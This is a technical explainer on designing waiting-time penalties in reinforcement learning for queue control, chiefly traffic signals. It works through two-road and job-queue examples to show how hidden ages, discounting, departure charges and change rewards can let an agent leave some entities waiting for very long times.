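# Penalising accumulated waiting time in reinforcement learning: hidden wait histories, state augmentation, discounting and average reward

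## Waiting, state and reward: the terms and a two-road example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. Engineers have tried it on many systems where people or things queue for a service, such as traffic lights, elevators and schedulers for computing jobs. The designer normally wants the controller to get through a lot of work without making anyone wait too long, and usually discourages long waits by subtracting a penalty for waiting time from the reward. Even with this penalty, an agent can earn a high reward while leaving one car or passenger waiting for a very long time. The reasons are easy to confuse because they all produce the same symptom.

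*FairSCOSCA* (2026), a paper on fairness at traffic signals, notes that road users often perceive very long waits as unfair, and that some then run the red light, which causes accidents. The learning studies it reviews therefore consider more than the average wait. One measures fairness by the largest delay of any vehicle, and another by the variation in waiting times.

### Terms for waiting

An entity is anything that waits for service, such as a vehicle, passenger, data packet, job or patient. Its age, d, is the time it has waited so far, and is defined only while the entity is still in the system. Its total wait, w, is the time it has waited when service comes. A car that reached the stop line 40 seconds ago and is still there has an age of 40 seconds and no total wait yet. If the light turns green 15 seconds from now, its total wait will be 55 seconds.

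Queue length, written q, is the number of entities waiting now. A queue of four cars has q = 4 whether their ages are 5, 5, 5 and 5 seconds or 5, 5, 5 and 300 seconds. The two queues differ in their head-of-line wait, the age of the oldest entity in the queue, which is 5 seconds in the first and 300 seconds in the second.

Queue length and waiting time are still connected. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) defines a waiting event as one vehicle waiting for one unit of time. The number of waiting events in a step equals the queue length in that step, so adding up the queue lengths over a period gives the total waiting time of all vehicles in that period. The total doesn't show how the waiting was divided among vehicles. For example, 600 vehicle-seconds could be sixty cars waiting ten seconds each or one car waiting ten minutes.

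Starvation means that the controller passes over an entity, or a whole class of entities, for a very long time or forever while it serves others. The threshold for "very long" is a choice, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) sets it at 60 seconds. Its "maximum starvation" is the longest unbroken period in which any approach to a junction has an average wait above 60 seconds. Because the measure averages over an approach, it can miss one car's long wait. If nine cars wait 10 seconds and one waits 300, the average is 39 seconds. The paper also reports the 99th percentile of waits, which describes the long end of the distribution and is less sensitive to extreme outliers.

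### States, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, set out the standard model. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the state s, and chooses an action a. One step later it receives a reward r and the next state s′. The model is a Markov decision process if one function,

p(s′, r | s, a),

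gives the probability of every next state and reward from the present state and action, and nothing earlier would change those probabilities.

What goes into the state is up to the designer. In the signal controller of Zheng and colleagues it is the list

s = (v₁, …, v_M, phase),

that is, the number of vehicles on each of M lanes and the set of lights now showing green. The action is either to keep the current phase or to move on to the next one in a fixed order, and the reward is minus the sum of the queue lengths. No entry in this state records how long any vehicle has been there.

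A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, so it uses only the present state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that in a Markov decision process some policy of this form is always optimal, and a policy that used the whole history could do no better. This guarantee holds only if the designer includes everything that matters in the state.

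The return is what the agent tries to maximise. For a task with a natural end, such as a game, it can be the plain sum of rewards, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. A traffic light has no last step, and over an endless run the plain sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number below 1, which turns the return into

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a reward k steps later has weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.37; with γ = 0.9, its weight is almost zero. Discounting keeps the sum finite whenever the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

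The average reward, or gain, deals with the endless run in another way. It is the long-run reward per step, with no discounting:

ρ = lim (H → ∞) of (1/H) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H],

where E stands for the expected value. The reward sequence 50, 0, 50, 0, … has an average reward of 25, and a reward in the millionth step weighs as much as one in the first. The limit need not exist for every process. Belomestny and colleagues secure it by assuming that under each policy the process settles, at a guaranteed speed, into one long-run distribution over states, whatever state it started from. That assumption deserves some suspicion where waiting is concerned, since a controller that never serves a queue lets the ages in it climb without limit and the process never settles.

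### The two-road junction

A small example is enough to distinguish the ways a waiting penalty can fail. A traffic signal controls the junction of a busy road and a side road, and at each step the agent gives one of them a green light.

Giving the busy road a green light earns 50, and giving the side road one earns nothing. The side road always holds exactly one car, because when the signal serves that car, the next arrives at once with age 0. When the busy road has the green, the age of the side-road car rises by 1.

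Two waiting penalties are of interest. The growing charge subtracts the car's current age at every step, including the step in which it gets its green. The flat charge subtracts 1 at every step, whatever the age. Here is a short stretch in which the agent serves the busy road three times, then the side road, then the busy road again:

| Step | Age of side-road car | Green for | Reward with growing charge | Reward with flat charge |
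|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | busy road | 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 1 | busy road | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 2 | busy road | 48 | 49 |
| 4 | 3 | side road | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | busy road | 50 | 49 |

The first car leaves with a total wait of w = 3. Over its stay, the growing charge adds up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, or w(w + 1)/2 in general. The flat charge adds up to 4, or w + 1 in general, which is proportional to the wait apart from one extra unit for the step of service. The gap widens quickly with the wait. For a car served at age 10, the growing charge totals 55 and the flat charge 11; for a car served at age 20, the totals are 210 and 21.

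The junction leaves out almost everything that makes real traffic hard. Arrivals are not random, the signal loses no time when it changes, and the busy road never runs out of cars. The side road's queue length is deliberately fixed at 1 so that the number of waiting cars doesn't indicate how long the car has waited.

### A reward is Markov relative to a state

A reward is Markov if the current state, the action and the next state together determine it. Suppose the state of the two-road junction records only what a simple lane detector would report, one car on the side road. At both step 1 and step 3 of the table, the state is "one car", the action is green for the busy road, and the next state is "one car" again. Yet the reward with the growing charge is 50 at step 1 and 48 at step 3. The reward is therefore non-Markovian under this description, because it depends on how many steps have passed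 since the side road last had a green.

If the state includes the age, the state and action together determine the reward: 50 − d for a green on the busy road and −d for a green on the side road. The state could instead hold the car's arrival time and a clock, since the age is the difference between the two. Either addition changes only the description of the problem, not the junction or the penalty. Whether a waiting penalty is Markovian therefore depends on what the state contains. Sutton and Barto make the general point when they call the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state".

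Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, introduced the decision process with non-Markovian rewards, in which the transitions depend only on the current state but the reward depends on the whole history of states. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand.

Rewards for timely service are also non-Markovian. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) lists among the typical cases a reward for reaching a goal within a given number of steps of the request, and mentions elevator control as a domain where some whole trajectories are better than others. The traditional remedy is state augmentation, in which the designer adds variables to the state until the reward becomes Markov. For example, if the reward is due only the first time a goal comes true,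 it is enough to add one bit that records whether the goal has been true before. Each policy for the augmented process corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original process with the same value, so an optimal solution of the augmented process gives an optimal solution of the original.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) states that augmentation is always possible "except for pathological cases". It adds that the early methods for building the extra variables assume complete knowledge of the model and the reward, and a learning agent with a fixed set of state variables has neither. This is less of an obstacle for waiting penalties, because the designer wrote the penalty and knows that the missing quantity is time. However, the sensors may not be able to measure it.

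Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, carry the argument over to fairness between people, which they say often depends on the history of decisions; waiting times for hospital admission and surgery are among their examples. They also give augmentation a compact form. The agent carries a memory m alongside the state, with a fixed starting value and an update rule

m′ = μ(m, a, s′),

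so that the new memory follows from the old memory, the action and the new state. At the two-road junction the memory is the age itself. It starts at 0, goes back to 0 after a green for the side road, and otherwise rises by 1.

Instead of saying that the reward depends on history, we can say that the ages are part of the true state but hidden from the agent. The literature on traffic and scheduling can slip between these two descriptions. Belomestny and colleagues define the second as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment moves through states s but the agent receives only observations o and must choose its actions based on those. The growing penalty is then Markov in the true state, although it looks erratic to the agent.

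An age-blind agent does not observe the ages and keeps no memory of the past. The definition excludes memory because an agent with memory may be able to work out an age it never observes. At the two-road junction, an agent that remembers its own past actions can work out the age exactly by counting the steps since the side road last had a green light, but remembering past observations does not help because the observation is "one car" at every step.

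### Where the penalty can fail

If an agent trained with a waiting penalty leaves the side-road car standing for far too long, the ages may be hidden, so that the agent cannot tell a car that has just arrived from one that has waited for a hundred steps. Discounting can also be the cause, even if the agent sees every age, because it shrinks the penalties that a long wait will bring later. The penalty itself may have the wrong shape, for instance if it is flat when the designer meant to penalise long waits more than short ones. Its timing may also be wrong, since a designer can penalise a wait while it lasts, when the car departs, or through the change in total waiting from one step to the next.

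## Which waiting penalties depend on history

If each waiting person adds a flat penalty of 1 per step, the total penalty for a step is the queue length q, so an agent that observes q needs no record of past waits to compute it.

### Summed waits and queue lengths

Suppose three cars wait at a junction over six steps, and a 1 marks each step in which a car is waiting:

| Car | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total wait w |
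|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | 3 |
| B | | 1 | 1 | | | | 2 |
| C | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Queue length q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Adding along a row gives one car's total wait, and adding down a column gives the queue length in one step. Both ways count the same nine marks, so

Σₙ wₙ = Σₜ qₜ,

where n runs over the cars and t over the steps. A car has age 1 in its first step of waiting here, and the charge stops when it is served. The extra unit for the step of service in the two-road table therefore disappears, and the flat charge for a car adds up to exactly w.

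*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) uses the same double counting to prove a well-known result of queueing theory, L = λW, where L is the average number in the system, λ is the average arrival rate and W is the average wait. In the table, L is 9/6 = 1.5, λ is 3/6 = 0.5 and W is 9/3 = 3. The proof doesn't require steady arrivals or any particular order of service.

The row totals are complete only because the junction is empty at the start and at the end. If the count stopped after step 4, the queue lengths would add up to 7 and car C would have waited only 2 of its 4 steps. Little covers this case with a second theorem, in which W is the waiting that falls inside the observed period. A flat charge likewise counts the waiting of cars still in the queue.

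### Queue length as the reward

Zheng and colleagues use this identity to justify the queue-length reward of their signal controller, LIT. Earlier reinforcement learning controllers used weighted sums of queue length, waiting time, delay and other measures, with no guarantee that a higher reward meant shorter journeys.

The proof considers N vehicles, the first of which arrives at time 0 and the last of which leaves at time τ. It sets γ to 1, so that the return is the plain sum of rewards, −Σₜ qₜ. By the identity, this is minus the total waiting time. A vehicle's travel time is its wait plus the time it needs to drive the road unhindered, l/μ, where l is the road's length and μ the free-flow speed. The average travel time is therefore

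(1/N) Σₜ qₜ + l/μ.

The signal affects only the sum, so the policy with the highest return also has the shortest average travel time. The paper states this result for the average queue length and treats τ as a constant. But τ can depend on the policy, because a slow controller takes longer to clear the vehicles, so it is safer to state the result for the sum. With γ below 1, late queueing counts for less than early queueing, and the equality no longer holds.

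The second claim is that the number of vehicles on each lane, v, and the current phase fully describe the system. On each lane the count changes by

v′ = v + f_in − c · f_out,

where f_in and f_out are the numbers of vehicles arriving and leaving per step, and c is 1 on green and 0 on red. If both flows are constant, the present counts, phase and action determine the next counts and phase. The agent never observes the flows, but it could work them out from how the counts change on red and on green. For real traffic, Zheng and colleagues argue that a day often divides into stretches of fairly steady flow, so the description is a good approximation.

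This state counts all vehicles on a lane, while the reward counts only those that are waiting. Six moving cars and six stopped cars give the same v, but the first lane adds 0 to the penalty and the second adds 6. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, object that the two situations may need different actions, and they use queue length as both state and reward. However, in the tests in *DynLight* (2022), which describes a controller that also sets how long each phase lasts, plain vehicle counts worked better than queue lengths, and counts for each 100-metre segment of road worked better still. Segment counts may help because they show roughly which cars are at the stop line and which are still approaching. The two papers differ over how best to describe the current traffic, and none of these descriptions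 includes ages.

Zheng and colleagues tested LIT in a traffic simulator with recorded traffic from two Chinese cities and Los Angeles. At all twelve junctions, LIT had a lower average travel time than three conventional controllers and three earlier learning methods, beating the best of them by 4 to 48 seconds. On a row of four junctions in Los Angeles, average travel time was 127 seconds with LIT and 375 with IntelliLight, the strongest earlier learning method. In artificial traffic with a uniform 550 vehicles per lane per hour, LIT nearly matched a classical formula that is optimal under those conditions.

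The steady-flow assumption mattered in one test, where the controller was trained on one day's traffic and run on the next. A version that stopped learning after the first day ended in a traffic jam when volume rose suddenly around 19:00, while a version that continued learning kept travel times low. This suggests that counts and phase alone did not give the version that stopped learning enough information about the new arrival rate.

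They also varied the state and the reward in the uniform traffic. All the states in this table include the current phase:

| State | Reward based on | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle counts | Queue length | 31.66 |
| Vehicle counts | Average waiting time | 37.32 |
| Vehicle counts | Average waiting time and queue length | 34.85 |
| Vehicle counts | Delay | 105.57 |
| Average waiting time | Queue length | 59.92 |
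| Average waiting time and vehicle counts | Queue length | 39.35 |
| Queue length | Queue length | 50.52 |

Adding the average waiting time to the state raised average travel time from 31.66 to 39.35 seconds. Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, because an agent can ignore it, so the loss must come from training. The result is weak evidence against showing ages to an agent, because the reward was the queue length, which doesn't depend on ages, and an average over vehicles hides the individual waits. The paper reports one average travel time for each combination, with no measure of spread, and doesn't report the longest wait.

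### The same queue lengths with very different waits

A server handles one waiting job per minute. Three jobs arrive together at minute 0, and one more arrives at every minute from 1 to 57, for a total of sixty. The server takes the last job at minute 59.

If the server takes the oldest job first, the first three jobs wait 0, 1 and 2 minutes, and each later job waits 2 minutes. If the server takes the newest job first, it serves one of the first three jobs immediately and then each new job as it arrives. The other two jobs from minute 0 stay in the queue until the arrivals stop, and wait 58 and 59 minutes.

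| | Oldest first | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Total wait (minutes) | 117 | 117 |
| Mean wait (minutes) | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Longest wait (minutes) | 2 | 59 |
| Sum of squared waits | 233 | 6,845 |
| Jobs that wait more than 1 minute | 58 | 2 |
| Jobs that wait more than 10 minutes | 0 | 2 |

The queue length is the same at every minute under both rules, so an agent whose reward is minus the queue length gets the same return from either, whether or not it can see ages. If new jobs kept arriving forever, the newest-first rule would never serve the two old ones, and the queue length would still be 2. Every served job would have a wait of 0, so the mean wait over served jobs would also be 0.

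At the two-road junction, too, the flat charge is 1 per step under every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best.

These differences follow from the shape of the cost. A convex cost, such as w², rises at least as much with each further step of waiting as with the one before. Vasicek (1977) proved in *An Inequality for the Variance of Waiting Time* that the expected convex cost is lowest when the oldest entity goes first and highest when the newest does, provided the order doesn't depend on how long each service takes. Li (1996) showed in *From FIFO to LIFO* that the ranking reverses for concave costs, which rise more and more slowly. For example, charging the square root of each wait gives about 83 for oldest first and 15 for newest first. Softening the penalty on long waits in this way gives the agent a reason to leave a few entities waiting for a very long time.

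The theorems don't apply directly to a traffic signal. Cars in a lane leave in the order they came, so the signal chooses between lanes, and each phase change adds time when no cars move. The order of service therefore affects how many cars get through. But the queue-length reward still has the same weakness. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* that such rewards can minimise total waiting while some vehicles wait intolerably long.

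### Turning a cost on total waits into a charge per step

Let C(w) be the cost the designer wants to put on a total wait of w, with C(0) = 0. An agent can pay it in instalments while the entity waits. At age d the charge is the cost of one further step,

c(d) = C(d) − C(d − 1).

When these charges are added from age 1 to age w, everything cancels except C(w).

For a squared penalty, take C(w) = w + αw², where α sets how much the squares count. Since d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1, the charge at age d is

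c(d) = 1 + α(2d − 1),

which is the charge that Raeis and Leon-Garcia use. With α = 2, a car that waits four steps pays 3, 7, 11 and 15, a total of 36, which equals 4 + 2 × 16. With α = 0 only the flat charge is left. The growing charge at the two-road junction is exactly half of the charge with α = 1. In the simulations of Raeis and Leon-Garcia, α = 2 gave shorter extreme waits than α = 0.

Adding the charge over everyone who is waiting gives

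Σ (1 + α(2d − 1)) = (1 − α)q + 2αD,

where D is the sum of the current ages. The charge for a step therefore depends only on the queue length and the summed ages. Two cars aged 10 and 50 cost the same at this moment as two cars aged 30 each.

The formula also clarifies a common kind of mixed reward. In the 44 studies reviewed in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), the combination of queue length and vehicle waiting time is the second most popular choice, though only five studies use it. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) includes both the number of queued vehicles and their cumulative waiting time, each with its own weight. If cumulative waiting time means the sum of current ages, a reward that charges aq + bD at each step costs each car

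aw + bw(w + 1)/2

in total. The weight b then sets how heavily the reward punishes long waits compared with short ones, so changing it changes which policy is best. If the term counts only the waiting added during the latest step, it equals the queue length and the reward is still flat.

A designer can penalise waits longer than K steps in two ways. The first is to apply a single penalty of 1 for each such wait, in the step in which the entity's age passes K. The entity adds no further penalty after that, so the agent has no reason to serve it. In the example of the sixty jobs, a limit of 1 minute makes newest first look much better than oldest first, with 2 violations against 58. The second way is to apply a penalty of 1 for every step beyond K. The total for a wait of w > K steps is then w − K, so the penalty keeps growing for as long as the entity waits.

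Penalties on the longest wait also come in two forms. One penalises the head-of-line wait at every step and depends only on the oldest entity present. The other penalises the longest wait over the whole run. Applied step by step, it penalises the agent only when the oldest wait exceeds the previous record, by the amount of the excess, so the state must also hold that record.

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sets the signals for vehicles and pedestrians on a university street. The controller's basic penalty multiplies the longest individual wait at a location by the number waiting there. A second version applies an exponential function to this penalty, which makes extreme values count much more. Over 10 runs, the exponential version reduced the maximum wait by 31.8% for vehicles and 17.8% for pedestrians compared with the basic penalty.

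The state in this experiment contains signal phases and occupancy over the last ten simulation steps but no individual waiting times, so neither penalty is Markov relative to it. A steeper penalty can evidently help an agent that doesn't observe individual waiting times, at least on a street where pedestrians waited 1.3 seconds on average and vehicles about 10. Poudel and colleagues did not test whether adding these times to the state would have reduced the longest waits further.

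### The information each penalty needs

A state can be enough to calculate the present penalty but not to predict later ones. Suppose again that one queue has cars aged 10 and 50 and another has two cars aged 30, and that the signal lets the oldest car through. The summed ages fall from 60 to 10 in the first queue and to 30 in the second, before the remaining car ages further. An agent that sees only q = 2 and D = 60 cannot tell which will happen. The state used by Raeis and Leon-Garcia contains the queue lengths, the summed ages on each approach and the phase. This determines their reward exactly, but it is enough to predict the next summed ages only when a green clears the whole approach or a red holds every car back.

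The table's third column lists the information that makes the reward Markov. The last column lists what the state needs, besides the signal phase and anything else that governs arrivals and service, to predict later penalties as well.

| Penalty | Charge in a step | Information that fixes the charge | Information needed to predict later charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the wait, w | q | Queue length | Queue length in each lane or class |
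| Squared, w + αw² | (1 − α)q + 2αD | Queue length and summed ages | The age of every waiting entity |
| One charge per wait longer than K | Number of entities now passing age K | That number | Every age up to K, and how many entities are past it |
| Each step beyond K | Number of entities older than K | That number | Every age up to K, and how many entities are past it |
| Head-of-line wait at each step | Age of the oldest entity | That age | The ages of the entities behind it as well |
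| Longest wait in the whole run | Rise in the record, if any | Oldest age and the record so far | Every age and the record so far |

The last column describes the general case, and a particular system may need less. For instance, if every green light empties a lane, the ages of the cars behind the first car never matter after the first car leaves.

A waiting penalty therefore does not always require the agent to know how long each entity has waited. If C(w) is proportional to w, the charge c(d) is the same at every age and the queue length is enough. Otherwise the charge varies with age, and the agent needs the individual ages or a summary of them that suits the penalty.

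## When the penalty is charged: while waiting, at departure or as a change

After choosing a penalty C(w) for a total wait of w, a designer must decide when to charge it. A running charge spreads the penalty over the wait, while a departure charge applies all of C(w) in the step in which the entity leaves. The two totals are equal if every entity eventually leaves and there is no discounting. Many traffic-signal controllers use a third form, in which the reward is the change in accumulated waiting from one decision to the next.

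### Charging at departure

With a departure charge, an entity that never leaves incurs no penalty. Suppose the agent at the two-road junction is penalised w² only when the side-road car gets its green. If the agent keeps the busy road on green forever, it receives a reward of 50 at every step, the highest the junction offers. Never giving the side road a green is therefore the best policy, whatever the discount factor, and no policy has a higher average reward.

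Discounting causes further trouble even if some rule forces the agent to serve everyone eventually. Seen from the moment of arrival, a charge of w² that falls due w steps later is worth γʷw². Its derivative is

γʷ · w · (2 + w ln γ),

which is zero at w = −2/ln γ. For γ = 0.99 this gives w = 199. Up to that point a longer wait costs more, and after it a longer wait costs less.

Comparing serving a car now with serving it one step later gives the same turning point. At age d, serving now incurs a penalty of d², and serving one step later incurs a discounted penalty of γ(d + 1)². At age 198 the penalties are 39,204 and 39,205, so serving now gives a slightly smaller penalty. At age 199 they are 39,601 and 39,600, and from then on postponing always gives the smaller penalty.

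Younger entities are not safe either if the agent can postpone for long enough. A car aged 10 costs 100 if it leaves now and about 98 if it leaves 900 steps later. The table compares the two ways of charging w² to one entity, discounted to its arrival with γ = 0.99:

| Total wait | Charged while waiting | Charged at departure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 90 |
| 100 | 5,295 | 3,660 |
| 199 | 11,821 | 5,359 |
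| 500 | 19,112 | 1,643 |
| 1,000 | 19,891 | 43 |
| Never leaves | 19,900 | 0 |

Discounting flattens the running charge too, but a longer wait always costs more.

The departure charge peaks at about 2/(1 − γ) − 1 steps, which is 19 for γ = 0.9 and 1,999 for γ = 0.999. A signal that makes a decision every five seconds reaches 19 steps after 95 seconds, so with γ = 0.9 the incentive to postpone can begin within a single long red light. If C(w) = w, the charge peaks after about half as many steps.

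Charging the penalty at departure can also require more information than charging it during the wait. A penalty proportional to each entity's wait and charged only at departure depends on the summed waits of the entities now leaving. The queue length is enough to compute the running penalty but not this sum, so charging at departure turns a Markov reward into a non-Markovian one for an agent that observes only queue lengths.

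In training runs of fixed length, the designer can close the loophole for unserved entities by charging C(d) for each one still waiting at the end. This works when rewards are not discounted. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, however, the final charge is multiplied by only about 0.00004 in the return calculated from the start of the run.

### Two totals behind one formula

The change reward in traffic-signal work usually has the form

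r(t) = W(t) − W(t + 1),

where W is the accumulated waiting time. Papers that use this formula don't always mean the same W.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2018), W covers every vehicle the controller has observed since the start, including those that have already crossed. This total, W_all, can never fall, so the reward is never positive, as noted in the paper. The change in W_all is the waiting that all vehicles have added since the last decision, which equals the sum of the queue lengths over that time. The reward therefore penalises each vehicle at a constant rate while it waits.

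The state in this controller is a 60 × 60 grid of each vehicle's position and speed. It contains no waiting times, and none are needed for this reward. In a simulated four-way junction, the trained controller reduced the average wait to about 26 seconds, compared with more than 35 seconds for two fixed timings. However, the agent makes one decision per signal cycle and also changes the cycle's length, so discounting per cycle favours short cycles, because each adds less waiting.

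Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, use the same formula but count only the vehicles still on the roads leading to the junction. Call this total W_now. When a vehicle crosses, its whole wait drops out of the sum, and the reward can be positive. If q is the waiting added during a step and L is the summed waits of the vehicles that leave, then

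r(t) = L(t) − q(t).

The agent pays a flat charge while a vehicle waits and gets all of it back when the vehicle leaves.

The refund depends on ages. Suppose four cars are waiting on one road and no others are nearby. A red light adds one step to each wait, and a green light lets all four cars leave at once:

| | Ages 5, 5, 5, 5 | Ages 5, 5, 5, 300 |
|---|---|---|
| W_now before the decision | 20 | 315 |
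| Reward from W_now after red | −4 | −4 |
| Reward from W_now after green | 20 | 315 |
| Reward from W_all after red | −4 | −4 |
| Reward from W_all after green | 0 | 0 |

An agent that observes only the queue of four cars can thus receive a reward of 20 or 315 for the same action in the same observed state. With W_all, the reward is the same for both queues.

Alegre and colleagues use a state that contains the current phase, the time since that phase began, and the vehicle density and queue for each phase. The elapsed time gives the agent some indirect information about how long vehicles have waited, because each signal in their simulated grid has only two phases, and the time since one road's green began is roughly the time the other road has been on red. A maximum green time of 50 seconds limits how long that red can last. They found that poorer sensing seemed to harm performance more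 than changes in the traffic pattern did, but neither of the two states they compared contains waiting times.

Other descriptions leave W ambiguous. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control by a Nash Deep Q-network Approach* (Zhang, Wang and Jiang, 2023) defines it as the cumulative waiting time of all vehicles in a 40-second epoch, which could mean either of the two totals or only the waiting added within the epoch. The state shows only vehicle positions, so whether it leaves out information that the reward needs depends partly on which of these quantities the reward uses.

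The change reward remains the default in SUMO-RL, a library for training signal controllers in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. The library's documentation page, *Traffic Signal*, lists the default as "diff-waiting-time". In October 2026, the project page for release 1.4.5 still described this reward as the change in W_now, the summed waiting times of all approaching vehicles. Hugging Face's *SUMO-RL Environment*, a newer package built around the library, keeps the same default and offers queue length, average speed and pressure (a comparison of incoming and outgoing vehicles) as alternatives.

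The library's default observation contains the current phase, the density and queue of each lane, and a yes-or-no entry for whether the minimum green time has passed. It has no waiting times and, unlike the state in the 2020 experiments, no elapsed phase time. A user who keeps the default observation and the default reward is therefore training on a reward that depends on waiting times the agent can't observe. The queue reward would suit the default observation better if the aim is to reduce total waiting. A user who wants to keep the change reward can write a custom observation that includes the accumulated waiting time on each lane, which a library function returns.

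### Adding up the changes

Most of the terms cancel when the changes are added over a run of T steps without discounting:

[W(0) − W(1)] + [W(1) − W(2)] + … + [W(T − 1) − W(T)] = W(0) − W(T).

With W_all, the sum is minus the total waiting during the run, so it still measures what the designer cares about. With W_now, the sum depends only on who is waiting at the beginning and end, so a controller that keeps everyone waiting for ten minutes and clears the junction just before the end gets the same sum as one that never lets a queue form.

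The average reward over the run is [W(0) − W(T)]/T. If W_now stays bounded, the average goes to zero as T grows, so every stable policy has an average reward of zero. An average-reward agent trained only on this change cannot distinguish good stable policies from bad ones.

At the two-road junction, suppose the agent also earns its usual 50 for each green on the busy road. If it serves the side road after every n greens on the busy road, the waiting charges and refunds in each cycle cancel out, and the average reward is

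50n/(n + 1).

This is 45 for n = 9, 49.5 for n = 99 and 49.95 for n = 999. If the agent never serves the side road, there is no refund and the average is 49. The agent always earns more by serving the car later, provided it eventually does, so there is no best n.

Discounting prevents the cancellation. W(1) appears as −W(1) in the first reward and as γW(1) in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)W(1). The same happens to every later term. As long as W doesn't grow exponentially, the discounted return is

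W(0) − (1 − γ)[W(1) + γW(2) + γ²W(3) + …].

No policy can change W(0), so an agent trained on the change in W_now tries to keep the discounted sum of later values of W_now small. Since W_now is the sum of the current ages, the penalty per time step grows as a wait gets longer. The same formula with W_all gives a constant penalty per time step of waiting.

The factor 1 − γ doesn't affect the best policy if the waiting penalty is the whole reward, but if the reward has other terms, it makes the penalty much weaker than it appears. For one car and γ = 0.99, a wait of 10 steps incurs discounted charges of 9.56 and a discounted refund of 9.04, so the net penalty is only 0.52. At the two-road junction with the same γ, adding the change in W_now to the usual 50 makes it best to serve the side-road car at age 119, compared with age 9 under the growing charge. Dividing the change by 1 − γ returns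 the best age to 9.

Even serving the car at age 119 gives a discounted return only 0.6% higher than never serving it. A learning algorithm with small errors in its value estimates could easily miss the difference.

### Changes in queue length

*A Reinforcement Learning Formulation of the Lyapunov Optimization* (Bae, Han and Sung, 2020) also uses a change reward, but for queue lengths. Lyapunov optimisation keeps the queues in a network stable while limiting a quantity such as power use. In the paper, a computing node has separate queues for speech-recognition, language-processing and face-recognition tasks. At each step, the controller divides the work between the node's processor and a remote cloud.

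The paper first considers a direct charge of −ρΣqᵛ, where the sum is over the queues, ρ is a positive weight and the exponent v is at least 1. It proves that maximising such a reward works towards a finite long-run average queue. For training, however, it replaces the direct charge with the change

−ρΣ[q(t + 1)ᵛ − q(t)ᵛ].

The argument for this replacement is based on how early and late steps are weighted. In a run of T steps that starts with empty queues, the plain average of qᵛ equals the sum of its one-step changes, with the change at step t weighted by (T − t)/T. These weights fall from 1 towards 0, as do the discount weights γᵗ. Bae and colleagues conclude that discounted changes roughly reproduce an equally weighted average, whereas a discounted direct charge gives too much weight to the queues at the start of each run.

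The approximation is poor at the paper's settings, γ = 0.999 and T = 5,000. Halfway through a run, the weight (T − t)/T is 0.5 and the discount weight is about 0.08. In an endless run, the formula for discounted changes applies to qᵛ just as it does to W. The change reward then gives early steps the same relative weight as the direct charge does, and differs from it only by a constant and the factor 1 − γ. Compared with the direct charge, it mainly makes the queue term a thousand times smaller relative to the cost of power and cloud computing.

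In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the learned controller with v = 1 achieved a better trade-off between queue length and cost than a standard Lyapunov method, and with v = 2 the trade-offs were similar. They varied the weight on the cost across runs, which makes up for the smaller queue term. They did not test charging for the queue directly, so the results don't show that charging for its change is better. They warn that without discounting, the changes cancel and only the final queue counts, so they recommend this reward only for discounted learning.

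Their state contains the queue lengths before and after new arrivals, so the state and action determine the change, apart from small corrections when a queue empties. For the state and action to determine a reward based on W_now, the state would need to include the accumulated waits.

### When total delay is a poor signal

A penalty applied throughout the wait can match the designer's goal exactly and still produce a poor controller. In *Traffic Signal Control with Cell Transmission Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, Chanloha, Chinrungrueng and colleagues (2015) wanted to minimise total delay at a junction of two one-way roads. A cell transmission model divides each road into short cells and tracks the number of vehicles moving between them, not individual vehicles. The delay in a time slot is the number of vehicles that cannot leave their cell.

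The study compared three penalties: the delay on both roads, the delay on the road with the red light, and the delay on the road with the green light. Penalising only the red-light delay led to less total delay than penalising the total itself, which surprised the researchers. The paper is inconsistent about when this holds. According to one passage, penalising red-light delay works better only when traffic is below the junction's capacity, and penalising green-light delay works slightly better above it. The later analysis, however, recommends penalising red-light delay at a junction with one overloaded road.

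That analysis takes a busy road with 13 arriving cars per slot and a minor road with 3. A green light lets through at most 6.9 cars. Counting only the cars that arrive in the slot, the penalties are:

| Penalty on | Green for busy road | Green for minor road |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on both roads | 9.1 | 13 |
| Red-light delay | 3 | 13 |
| Green-light delay | 6.1 | 0 |

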